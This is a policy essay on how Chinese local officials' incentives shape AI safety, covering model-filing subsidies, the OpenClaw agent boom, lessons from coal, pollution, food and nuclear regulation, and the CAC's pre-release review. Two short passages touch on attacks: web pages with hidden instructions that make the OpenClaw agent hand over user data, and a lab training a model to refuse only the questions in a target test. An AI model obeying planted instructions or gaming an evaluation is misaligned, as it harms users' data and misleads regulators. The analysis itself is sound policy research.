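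The national Five-Year Plan has no main indicator for AI risk, so it gives local officials little to copy. Some AI accidents might still fall under older vetoes. A failure that killed factory workers could trigger the workplace safety veto, and one that brought crowds onto the streets could trigger the social order veto. Neither would apply to a lab that ignored a warning if no accident followed.

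### Rewards for approved models

Before a company offers a generative AI model to the Chinese public, it has to file the model with regulators, who review its security. Local governments have made these filings an industrial target. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 registry records and found that dozens of cities pay companies for each filing, usually between 500,000 and 5 million yuan. Xuhui district in Shanghai raised its reward from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million (about US$715,000) in 2025. In its *Measures to Support the AI Industry*, Longgang District in Shenzhen also promises money for each model that passes the national procedure.

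These are large sums for a small company. MiniMax, one of the better-known Chinese labs, reported spending about US$535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, which is less than Xuhui's maximum reward. Each approval also helps the district, because many local governments cite the number of models in their area as evidence of innovation.

The rewards could help safety a little by giving companies a reason to register and helping small firms pay for the testing and paperwork. The danger is that a district with a target for approvals will want them quickly and won't welcome a refusal. The local internet regulator's staff may depend on the district's leaders for promotion. Qian suspects that companies made some filings to get the subsidy, but gives no evidence that reviewers have lowered their standards to help them.

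The rewards also encourage officials to add models to the registry more than to scrutinize the most capable ones. The registry generally lists model families rather than individual versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and the more capable R1 appear as a single entry. A district can raise its count by attracting another customer-service model, but not by requesting another review when a lab already on the list releases a much more powerful version. Hangzhou offers up to 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens, but that threshold is far too low to single out frontier models, which are trained on trillions.

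### The rush to DeepSeek and Xi's complaint

Local governments were just as eager to use AI themselves once they had a Chinese model to be proud of. Within weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, city and district governments, including some in Shenzhen, were installing its models on their own networks. Among companies, Qian found a jump in registrations of services built on existing models about three months after the release. Approval usually takes two or three months, so many of these companies must have applied almost at once.

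Nobody has a good count of what the governments did with DeepSeek, because the registry covers only services for the public. The public services Qian found were modest. By November 2025, public hospitals had registered five AI medical assistants and state-controlled banks had registered seven customer-service assistants. Some governments may have done little more than set up a chatbot and announce it. This would limit both the danger and the benefit, although an office that installs a model in a hurry may also be careless about what data it gives the model.

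In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked a national conference on cities whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. The question was a rebuke about waste and duplication, not dangerous models, and it didn't set a limit for any particular province. A month later the State Council sent all of them its AI Plus programme, which promotes the use of AI. The two messages don't strictly conflict, because a province can use AI without developing its own AI industry. A cautious governor could have read them as advice to buy AI services from another province, but most governors probably found it safer to have some local AI industry to report.

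### Subsidies for a risky agent

The AI agent OpenClaw was a test of this in early 2026. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025. Users give it access to their files, email and accounts, and it carries out tasks such as booking flights. Anyone can install it for free, and Chinese users called it "the lobster" after its logo. In Shenzhen, children and retirees joined developers at a session where the technology company Tencent helped people install it, according to the Reuters report *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings* (Baptista, 2026).

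The central government first warned about OpenClaw on 5 February, when MIIT's vulnerability database described "relatively high security risks" in some versions, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. On 7 March, Longgang district published ten draft measures to support OpenClaw. High-tech zones in Wuxi and Hefei and the city of Changshu followed, then districts in Hangzhou and Nanjing. Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counted six draft packages within a week. They looked almost identical and offered as much as 20 million yuan to a single recipient.

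Longgang District's *Measures to Support the Development of OpenClaw and One-Person Companies* proposed covering up to 40 per cent of the cost when a company bought or built an OpenClaw system, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year. It also proposed free installation and prizes of up to 1 million yuan for model projects in several fields, including government services. Promising start-ups could receive up to 10 million yuan in equity investment, according to Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026). The measures were a draft for public comment, so these are proposed amounts rather than actual payments.

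Within days, the central authorities told state agencies and the largest state banks not to install OpenClaw on office computers, The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reported on 11 March. Some employees couldn't even install it on personal phones that used the office network. On 14 March, Longgang held an OpenClaw conference with Moonshot AI, where the lab's engineers installed the agent for free and handed out trial access to Moonshot's own version, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*.

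In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team explained the risks in more detail, such as web pages with hidden instructions that make the agent hand over its user's data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and posts about it soon passed a million views on one social network.

The districts hadn't disobeyed anyone. The February warning concerned particular versions, and the March notices applied to state bodies. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* noted that there was no unified national policy and that the centre seemed to be tacitly allowing local experiments. Baptista found that the districts had presented their drafts as part of AI Plus, so they could say they were doing what Beijing had asked. As safeguards, Wuxi's draft required cloud platforms that offered OpenClaw to block its access to sensitive data directories, and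 proposed a centre to help companies with compliance.

The central agencies seem to have found the risk quickly and protected the state's own computers, while local governments kept promoting the product to everybody else. Districts began offering subsidies more than a month after the first warning, which doesn't seem to have deterred them. A local leader could take credit for the number of new one-person companies by the end of the year. If the agent leaked a resident's bank details, the resident would probably blame the software.

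The warnings affected both users and standards. Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that many people switched to Chinese versions and platforms, which they considered safer. This also suited Chinese technology companies. TC260, the standards committee, drafted a guide to installing, using and removing OpenClaw. It then published a 90-page report on agents that identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most of that report deals with practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use. The episode is evidence of how China handles an insecure consumer product. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would be a much harder case, in which a warning would have to come before release.

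### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why a local leader might accept a serious risk. Suppose that hosting a frontier lab adds 10 percentage points to a mayor's chance of promotion over a four-year term. The lab has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a serious incident, or 3.9 per cent over the term (1 − 0.99⁴). Superiors blame the city for one incident in four, and blame cuts the mayor's chance of promotion by 80 points. The mayor's expected loss is 3.9 per cent of 80, divided by four, or about 0.8 points, compared with a gain of 10.

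Harsher punishment barely changes the result. If the mayor is certain to take the blame and loses 100 points, the expected loss is only 3.9 points. Even with this maximum penalty, the yearly risk of an incident would have to reach about 2.6 per cent to cancel out the benefit of hosting the lab, compared with about 16 per cent under the original penalty and uncertain blame.

Blame for an AI incident could easily be as uncertain as the example assumes. It is clear which county a mine explosion happened in. But a criminal in Chengdu might attack a company in Brazil using a model that was trained in Hangzhou and then altered by somebody else. Hangzhou's mayor could reasonably deny that the city was involved.

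Inspecting for warning signs works much better than punishing rare disasters. Suppose the lab has ignored warnings about its model, and outside inspectors have a 30 per cent chance each year of discovering this. Over four years, they have a 76 per cent chance of discovering it at least once. If the mayor loses 15 points when they do, the expected loss is about 11.4 points, more than the lab is worth, although the penalty is less than a sixth of the harshest one above. The mayor can avoid this loss and keep the lab by making it deal with the warnings.

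This depends on inspectors who can recognise a warning sign and who don't report to the mayor. Otherwise, local officials would have every reason to keep warning signs from being found. The example also treats a career as a sum of points, which real officials don't. A mayor who fears prison or disgrace may avoid even a small chance of disaster, and research on promotion suggests that the benefits of a lab may be worth fewer than 10 points.

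### Why officials may be too cautious

It can also be argued that Chinese officials worry too much about risk. Political incidents are more frequent than technical disasters, and superiors can see them at once. If a local company's chatbot insults a national leader, a screenshot is enough to prove it. By the same kind of calculation, if such an incident has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year and brings certain blame and a loss of 40 points, the mayor can expect to lose almost 14 points over the term. A public chatbot that adds only 10 points to the mayor's prospects is then no longer worth having, and an official who accepts one will insist on heavy filtering.

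Officials have probably grown more anxious under Xi, whose anti-corruption campaign and tighter Party discipline have made the consequences of mistakes more severe. The box-ticking that the Foreign Policy Research Institute described is one way of avoiding blame. Beijing asks for tolerance of failed trials in the AI Plus document, which suggests that officials are reluctant to take risks. Overcautious officials might delay useful medical software, for example, because no one would punish them for the patients it could have helped.

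Fear of blame doesn't necessarily make AI safer. An official who expects punishment for any incident has good reason to hide small ones, yet regulators often learn from small incidents that a large one is possible. The official may also demand extensive assessments from a lab for self-protection, without caring about the results.

Some districts offered millions of yuan in subsidies for OpenClaw a month after a central ministry's database had warned about it. Local officials seem to be cautious about politics but willing to take risks for growth. Most of them will see a dangerous capability as a source of growth if the model breaks no political rule.

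## Whether mobilisation has worked for safety in other industries

Coal mines, chemical plants and dairies also bring cities jobs and tax revenue, and Beijing has spent more than two decades trying to make local officials take the harm from these industries seriously. It has mostly used the same tools it uses to promote growth: numerical targets, personal responsibility for local leaders and sudden orders from above. This led to some large improvements, but officials also reported improvements to their superiors that had not happened.

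### Coal mines

*Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) reports that at least 3,598 people died in Chinese coal mine accidents in 2007, compared with 34 in the United States. China mined a little over twice as much coal, so its death rate per tonne was nearly fifty times the American rate.

Jia and Nie compared coal mine death rates across provinces from 1995 to 2005, a period in which supervision of the mines changed twice. In March 1998 the central government handed management of the key state mines to the provinces. In February 2001 it set up the State Administration of Coal Mine Safety and took supervision back. Death rates rose sharply during the three years of provincial control. Higher output doesn't explain the rise, since death rates tended to be lower when production was higher.

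Their explanation is collusion. In their model, a mine owner can dig safely or bribe the local government to permit a cheaper, more dangerous method. The dangerous method is worthwhile for the owner if the extra profit exceeds the bribe, the cost of arranging the deal and the expected fine. The expected fine is *m* × *p* × *f*, where *p* is the chance of an accident, *m* is the chance that outsiders find out and *f* is the size of the fine. Officials make a similar calculation, but they risk their careers instead of a fine. After 81 miners died in a flooded mine in Nandan county in 2001, local officials helped the owner hide the accident. The head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years.

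An illegal deal requires trust, and officials probably find it easier to make one in their home province. Jia and Nie therefore looked up the careers of all 71 vice-governors who had been responsible for industrial safety. During the years of provincial control, death rates were about 100 per cent higher where this official was a native of the province. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), more cautiously describes a correlation between decentralisation and deaths that is stronger under locally born regulators. The caution is reasonable, because every province changed at the same time and something else about those three years may have made mines more dangerous. The difference between native and outside officials is harder to dismiss, since it compares provinces in the same years.

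Political protection has a similar effect outside mining. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) found that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at unconnected ones. The gap was smaller in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to be promoted, so career pressure on regulators seems to weaken this protection.

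Such pressure also affects the reported numbers. From 2004 the central government gave each province yearly "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident, and officials who exceeded one risked their promotion. In a separate study of the ceilings, the same two economists found many reported totals just under the limit and few just over it. Some officials must have adjusted the count. Safer workplaces alone wouldn't produce such a sharp break, because nobody can plan how many people the last accident of the year will kill.

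Coal mining did become much safer, though. Official figures show nearly 7,000 deaths in 2002 and only a few hundred a year by the late 2010s. Officials can leave a few deaths out of a provincial total, but they would struggle to hide thousands every year from miners' families and the press. Over the same period, the government closed thousands of small mines, and the large ones that remained used more machinery and fewer people underground. Part of the improvement therefore came from having far fewer mines to inspect.

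### Factories upstream of a water monitor

Around 2000, the water in about 70 per cent of China's rivers was unsafe to drink. The environment ministry already had monitoring stations on the main rivers, but their readings had little effect on anyone's career until 2003, when the central government began to set water quality targets and consider the results when deciding promotions.

A water-monitoring station detects only the pollution that flows down to it. An official who wants a good reading therefore has a strong reason to control a factory two kilometres upstream, but hardly any reason to control a factory the same distance downstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compares upstream and downstream factories between 2000 and 2007. Engineers had chosen most of the station sites in the 1990s for the river's depth, speed and width, so the factories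 on either side of a station should otherwise have been much alike.

The polluting factories just upstream emitted over 57 per cent less organic pollution, which the ministry measured as chemical oxygen demand (COD). They were also over 24 per cent less productive, mainly because they had bought treatment equipment that added nothing to their output. The productivity gap appeared only in polluting industries and after 2003. It was large where the city's Party secretary was young enough for promotion, and small and statistically insignificant where the secretary was near the age limit. Research on growth has found only weak evidence that good results win promotions, but these officials evidently thought that the readings affected their chances.

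Average river water quality at the stations also improved, by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, and the country's industrial COD emissions fell by 27.6 per cent between 2000 and 2007. He and colleagues estimate the cost at more than 800 billion yuan in lost industrial output. This is good evidence that career pressure can reduce a hazard and that officials will accept a serious economic loss to do it.

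Local governments accepted lost productivity mainly at factories upstream of monitoring stations, where cuts in pollution would improve the readings. They charged these factories more in discharge fees than downstream ones, although the upstream factories polluted less. State-owned companies showed no significant loss of productivity, perhaps because they were powerful enough to resist, though the sample was small. In *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, Chen, Kahn and colleagues found that uneven enforcement moved polluting industry up the Yangtze, where its waste harmed more of the river. Officials there also had little reason to control petroleum and other pollutants that were more harmful than COD but had no target. In *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity*, He, Wang and Zhang (2018) reproduce an internal order from one city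 government that temporarily closed a list of polluting firms in December 2017. How long the firms stayed closed depended on the readings at three monitoring stations.

### Who runs the air monitors

Some water stations tested the water automatically and sent the results straight to Beijing, while others relied on technicians. A study by He and colleagues found a significantly larger productivity loss upstream of the automatic stations, which suggests that officials had less need to clean the water where people could adjust the readings.

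Air monitoring offers more direct evidence of false readings. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the pollution that cities reported just before and just after their monitors were automated. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. *Replication* (Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney, 2024) reproduced the result and found no meaningful jump in satellite measurements, which suggests that the air itself had not suddenly become dirtier. According to the 2020 working paper by Greenstone, He and colleagues, under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, so residents had probably been buying too little protection because they believed the old figures.

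Automatic monitors still need maintenance, and at first each city's own environmental bureau did it. Some officials had water sprayed near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became too low to believe. In 2016 the environment ministry therefore gave the operation of nearly all 1,497 stations to six private companies. The central government chose and paid the companies, and gave each one cities scattered over several provinces so that no company would get too close to any local government.

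Many cities still formed close ties with the companies that ran their monitors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined the other contracts that cities gave these companies. After the reform, the probability that a city had given a contract to the company running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After such a contract, pollution readings fell at the stations but not in satellite data. The cities also took less action over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities the contracts cancelled 65 to 130 per cent of any improvement from the reform.

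Satellite measurements are less precise, and the study infers the deals from contracts and readings. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason why a contract with the monitoring company would make the air cleaner only at that company's stations. The ministry had designed the outsourcing contracts to prevent local influence. It had outsourced the work partly because it lacked enough professional staff to run the stations itself.

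### Closing the good factories with the bad

Beijing can also give an order so crude that anyone can check whether officials have obeyed it. Van der Kamp calls this "blunt force regulation" in *Clean Air at What Cost?*, which begins with the city of Linyi in Shandong. In February 2015, after inspectors found major violations at 13 of Linyi's 15 largest companies, the environment ministry summoned the mayor. Five days later the city ordered 57 of its largest factories to stop production and another 412 factories to reduce their output. It cut off electricity to an entire industrial park at midnight, including factories that regulators had confirmed were obeying the law.

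The closures lasted for months, until a looming debt crisis forced the city to lift them. A senior official estimated that they had eliminated 60,000 jobs and caused defaults on 100 billion yuan of loans. Fine particle pollution fell by 25 per cent between January and May. If that figure compares May with January, the end of winter heating must explain some of the fall.

Linyi was an extreme case of a common practice. Between 2010 and 2015, thousands of factories in 11 polluting industries had to stop or cut production in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities. Van der Kamp found that these measures improved air quality more than conventional regulation did.

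Crude orders are easier to supervise. To check whether a city is regulating a hundred factories properly, the ministry needs emissions data from each one and somebody who can interpret them, but it can tell whether all hundred have closed just by looking. *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control* (van der Kamp 2023) argues that the closures are meant to frighten officials into obeying Beijing more than to frighten factories into obeying the standards. Closing every factory can also help local officials. *Clean Air at What Cost?* (Goron 2023) discusses an interview in which one of them explained that it avoids awkward questions about which official had ignored a particular violation.

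Closing clean companies along with dirty ones makes ordinary regulation harder. A company that has paid for clean equipment loses that money if the city closes it anyway, so the next company has less reason to pay. After one crackdown, officials urged the owner of a surviving recycling business to move to an approved industrial park, but the owner refused, asking, "will that really make me clean enough?" Polluting industries often revived within months of a campaign, and central inspections had little lasting effect on pollution. Anti-corruption investigations were associated with lower pollution, possibly because they broke up arrangements between officials and companies.

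The number of environmental staff and automatic emissions monitors has grown a great deal, so the closures could be a temporary measure while China builds better institutions. But Goron's interview also reports that China was using blunt closures and standards-based regulation with similar intensity, and that closures hadn't declined as regulation grew. The local governments in these cases could stop a factory overnight but couldn't be relied on to make it treat its waste, which in the terms used for AI means they were using mobilisation capacity in place of regulatory capacity.

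### Food and vaccines

In July 2008, investigators discovered that producers had added melamine, a chemical used to make plastics, to infant milk formula. *A Problem of Scale* (Cody, 2018) reports that six babies died, up to 300,000 fell ill or suffered other effects, and 21 companies were involved. The standard test estimated protein from nitrogen, and melamine contains a lot of nitrogen, so the contaminated milk passed the test and looked more nutritious.

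Food safety remained a problem despite strong political attention. The Paulson Institute's *How China Can Fix Its Food Safety System* cites a 2012 survey in which 41 per cent of Chinese respondents called it a serious problem. In *On Feeding the Masses*, Yasuda attributes the problem to the size of the food system, rejecting the usual explanations of corruption, weak state capacity and stubborn officials. China has more than 200 million farming households, and a rule strict enough to be useful for a large exporter may be impossible for a farmer with five cows to follow.

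The government tried national coordination bodies, enforcement campaigns, model production zones and separate rules for different parts of the industry. None of these solved the problem of scale. A model zone can show that safe production is possible, but someone still has to pay for the same equipment and supervision on millions of other farms. In Yasuda's account, unlike Jia and Nie's, even honest officials would have struggled, because there were too few inspectors. Corruption probably made matters worse.

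China has only a few dozen vaccine manufacturers, so inspectors can visit them all. In 2018 regulators found that Changsheng, a manufacturer in Changchun, had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine. It had also sold hundreds of thousands of doses of a substandard vaccine for infants. The government fined it about 9.1 billion yuan and dismissed senior officials. In 2019 China passed a separate vaccine law, with heavier penalties and electronic tracking of vaccines from factory to patient. In 2022 the World Health Organization judged that China's vaccine regulation met its standard for a stable and well-functioning system.

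That outside assessment of the institution is a better basis for confidence than a few years without another scandal, but it doesn't measure how much the reforms reduced falsification. It is also discouraging that a vaccine company was still able to cheat on tests ten years after the government learned from the melamine scandal that manufacturers do this.

### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Civil aviation is the most encouraging case. In an interview for Asterisk's *China's Policy Failures*, Yasuda describes how the Civil Aviation Administration of China ran safety pilot projects involving Boeing, Airbus and a consortium of airlines. The safety record improved dramatically and quickly. Chinese airlines then had no fatal passenger jet crashes between August 2010 and March 2022, when a China Eastern crash killed 132 people.

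Everyone involved wanted flights to be safe. An airline can't easily hide a crash, a manufacturer loses sales if its aircraft seem unsafe, and foreign authorities can refuse entry to airlines that fall below international standards. China also had only a modest number of airlines to supervise. Yasuda points out that the same regulator did much worse at balancing capacity and efficiency, and China had some of the world's worst flight delays. Airlines, airports and other users of the airspace all want to prevent crashes, but punctuality requires trade-offs between them.

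This is an expert's account and does not measure how much each factor contributed. Flying became safer in most of the world as aircraft and training improved, and China would have gained from that even with a mediocre regulator.

Nuclear power has still fewer operators, and the state owns nearly all of them. A central regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, licenses each reactor and keeps inspectors near the plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has sent teams to review its work. China has had no serious reactor accident, but this is weak evidence that its regulator is better than average. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for around 20,000 reactor-years and had three famous disasters, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. China's reactors have run for less than 1,000. At the world's average rate, the expected number of such accidents in China would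 be below 0.15, so a regulator of average quality would most likely have had none.

China's response to Fukushima is more informative. After the accident in March 2011, the State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants for about a year and a half and ordered safety checks at existing ones, even though it was eager to expand the industry and the accident had happened in another country. It could do so partly because every plant already needed its approval.

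### When pressure became safety

Central pressure improved safety most in industries where officials could measure the harm, local governments couldn't adjust the measurements, there were few sites, and inspectors understood what they were inspecting, but few industries met all four conditions.

| Industry | Measurable harm | Monitor beyond local control | Few sites | Competent inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
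| Coal | Yes, deaths | Partly, after 2001 | No, but far fewer than before | Unclear |
| River pollution | Yes, for targeted pollutants | Mostly at automatic stations | No | Unclear |
| Air pollution | Yes | Often not, even after outsourcing | No | Too few |
| Food | Partly, since producers can fool tests | No | No | Too few |
| Civil aviation | Yes, crashes and faults | Yes | Yes | Yes, with foreign help |
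| Nuclear power | Mostly faults short of an accident | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table rests on judgement, and six industries are too few to work out which condition matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a specialised national inspectorate is feasible for an industry with a handful of expensive plants but not for one with millions of farms. The river case shows that career pressure on officials produces some real improvement even when several conditions are missing, but mainly in what they have to report.

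### How far frontier AI resembles these industries

AI should be easy to supervise in one respect, because only a handful of frontier labs train the most capable models. A national regulator could have staff who know every lab well, as a nuclear inspectorate does, and wouldn't need to depend on the city governments that subsidise the labs. But this advantage lasts only as long as the labs control their models. Supervising everyone who uses an open-weight model would be much more like supervising a large number of farms.

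The harm from AI is harder to measure. Two competent laboratories can agree on the COD reading of a water sample, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and experts dispute how well any test predicts what a determined attacker could do with it. The melamine case suggests that if Beijing made one test a target, a lab might train its model to refuse the questions in that test, while the dangerous knowledge remained available to anyone who rephrased a request or retrained an open-weight copy. Officials would also have little reason to look for dangers outside the test, just as those on the Yangtze neglected petroleum.

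Most of the industries with clear improvements had frequent accidents to learn from. When thousands of miners die each year, a one-fifth fall in deaths is visible within a year or two, and inspectors can learn something about the causes from each disaster. If AI had a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and good regulation halved it, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 82 per cent to 90 per cent. Because a decade without a catastrophe would be likely either way, the government could learn almost nothing from it about whether its policy had worked.

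Nuclear regulators have the same problem and deal with it by studying small failures, such as a faulty valve or an unplanned shutdown. They understand reactors well enough to know which failures could lead to a disaster. AI regulators may be able to do something similar for cyber attacks, because criminals will probably use models for many small attacks before anyone manages a very large one. A biological attack or the loss of control of a model might come with much less warning. Death ceilings, or any other target based on past accidents, would do little to prevent these.

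Tracking computing power is probably the most promising equivalent of automatic monitoring. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips for weeks or months, and data centres could report their use directly to Beijing. If the monitoring system proposed in the Five-Year Plan were adapted for this purpose, a regulator could use it to detect a large training run before the model existed. The system wouldn't show what the model would be able to do, so someone would still have to test it. However carefully Beijing selects the testers, Fisman and colleagues' findings on air monitors are a reason to check what other business they do with the labs and the labs' host cities.

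If routine supervision fails, the state could use blunt force, for example by banning the release of any model above a certain size until further notice. Officials could easily check whether the few large labs had obeyed, and the response to Fukushima suggests that Beijing is sometimes willing to pause an industry it values. But a ban would hold back careful labs along with careless ones and give both less reason to spend money on safety. Linyi closed its factories after years of pollution and the air could still recover, but a ban on an open-weight model would have to come before its release.

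## The algorithm registry and pre-release review of generative AI

The CAC's review of new chatbots is the closest equivalent in AI to the approval that every new nuclear plant needs. Officials can try out a model before its launch and delay the launch if they are dissatisfied. The review grew out of a registry for the algorithms that decide what people see in news, video and shopping apps.

### From recommendation algorithms to chatbots

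China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They apply to software that selects, ranks or filters what users see, and to the systems that assign orders to delivery drivers. Users can turn off personalised recommendations, and companies may not use a customer's habits to charge unfair prices. A provider must also declare its algorithm to the CAC if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a vague condition that officials can apply to most popular apps.

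The declaration describes the type of algorithm and where the provider uses it, and includes the provider's own assessment. Providers had until ten working days after the service started to submit it, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Officials therefore seem to have wanted a record of algorithms already in use rather than the power to approve them first. The requirement attracted little attention until August 2022, when the CAC published the first thirty declarations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), they included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

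The deep synthesis rules followed in January 2023. They apply to software that generates or alters text, images, voices, video and virtual scenes. They repeat the duty to declare algorithms and extend it to companies that supply the technology to other businesses. Baidu has declared its ERNIE model twice, once for its own app and website and once for the version it sells to companies. Most generative AI falls within the definition of deep synthesis, so chatbot developers still declare their algorithms under these rules.

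The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a softened version of the CAC's April 2023 draft, took effect on 15 August 2023. Developers only have to take "effective measures" to improve accuracy and reliability, whereas the draft required them to guarantee the truth of their data and outputs. The final version also dropped the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model after a company discovers unlawful output. The draft referred to an older security assessment in which the police take part. Seven agencies signed the final measures, but Bit Wise found that the CAC alone was responsible for enforcing the filing requirement.

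The most important change for frontier safety was to the rules' scope. The draft wasn't limited to services for the public, but the final measures are, and they exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption is reasonable for a factory that wants a tool to search its own manuals, but it also allows a frontier lab to train a very capable model and use it in its own research for months without telling the CAC. If a lab ever loses control of a model, it could easily happen during this period, and a thief could also steal the model before any official had seen it.

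### How a new chatbot gets approved

Bit Wise reconstructed the procedure a Chinese company follows to launch its own model as a chatbot, using official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. It found that the procedure was informal and kept changing, so details may have changed again since.

The company first declares its algorithm through the CAC's online system. This is mostly a formality, and some products need nothing more. A public chatbot also needs what lawyers call a large model filing, which is much harder. Bit Wise reports conflicting accounts of whether the company starts the second filing itself or waits for the CAC to request it.

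For the filing, the company tests its own model and writes a report on the results. It submits the report to the provincial CAC office with its user agreement, list of blocked keywords, test questions and rules for workers who label training data. It also creates test accounts so that officials can use the chatbot before the public does.

Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said they just forward the documents to Beijing. Practice may differ by province. Several lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced testing to other organisations, but Bit Wise couldn't find out which ones. If the reviewers don't like the chatbot's answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. The company can't formally fail, but it can remain stuck at this stage for a long time.

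When the central CAC accepts the filing, the provincial office announces it and the central CAC adds it to a national list. The company can then launch the chatbot and must display the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page.

The whole process usually takes two to five months, according to Qian. A company can apply only after it finishes developing the model, so the delay comes just when it wants to start earning money. A few products take much longer. In July 2026 Apple's AI features for the iPhone, which use Alibaba's Qwen model in China, passed an important regulatory step after what Li (2026), in *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration*, called a prolonged delay. Apple is an American company in a politically sensitive market, so its wait is a poor guide to how long a Chinese lab would wait. Even the usual two to five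 months would probably be long enough to test a model seriously for dangerous capabilities, if the CAC had the staff to do it.

Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews mostly support Sheehan. Registration is a licence in practice, because a company has to give officials access to an unreleased product, change it at their request and wait for their acceptance, and it risks a penalty if it launches without that acceptance.

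There is much less evidence about what officials test. The CAC hasn't published its methods, and everyone interviewed for Bit Wise agreed that content security was the main concern. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't count the models it has held back or find out why. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr estimated that about 45 per cent of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. But academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to launch them, so the models without a completed filing weren't necessarily rejected. Bit Wise reports no case in which the CAC delayed a model because of a dangerous capability.

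### Model filings and application registrations

A company that connects its app to a model another company has already filed, without modifying the model, only has to register the app with the local CAC office. If it trains an open-weight model further, it needs a full filing.

The easier procedure reduces the central CAC's workload. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering giving only high-risk models the thorough review. That August, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to simplify the process and reduce its cost to companies.

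Treating an application more lightly than a model makes sense for content security, because a filed model will give much the same answers in a bank's app as in its developer's own. The approach is less suited to AI agents, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do much more damage when an application gives it access to a user's email and bank account, as OpenClaw does. Reviewers of the original model may never have tested it with such access, and a local office with few technical staff may not know what to look for.

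The CAC's notices show how quickly both lists have grown. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024, and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) gives those for the end of 2025. The February 2026 totals come from *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and the June totals come from *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (TMTPost, 2026). The newest totals are in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November. The remaining figures follow from the additions in each notice.

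| End of month | Services with a completed model filing | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations are growing even faster, with local offices adding 224 in September and October, over three times as many as in May and June. Local subsidies probably explain part of this growth, so the totals are a poor measure of either innovation or safety.

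The filing counts are more useful as a measure of the reviewers' workload. The CAC accepted 133 filings in September and October, more than three per working day. It could still review a few important models in depth if it dealt with the others quickly, and most of the 133 were probably small or specialised. But the published procedure has no separate category for the most capable models, and nobody outside the CAC knows how reviewers divide their time.

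### The standard behind the review

The 2023 measures are too general to test a model against, so in February 2024 the standards committee TC260 issued TC260-003, a technical document on how developers should assess their services. A draft national standard followed in May 2024, and the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it isn't legally binding by itself. In practice, developers can hardly ignore it, because it covers how to prepare much of what the CAC asks for in a filing.

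Companies helped write the standard. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the final version, lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax among the drafting organisations, together with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The committee probably needed the companies' knowledge of how models work, but this also meant that the labs helped set the requirements for their own models.

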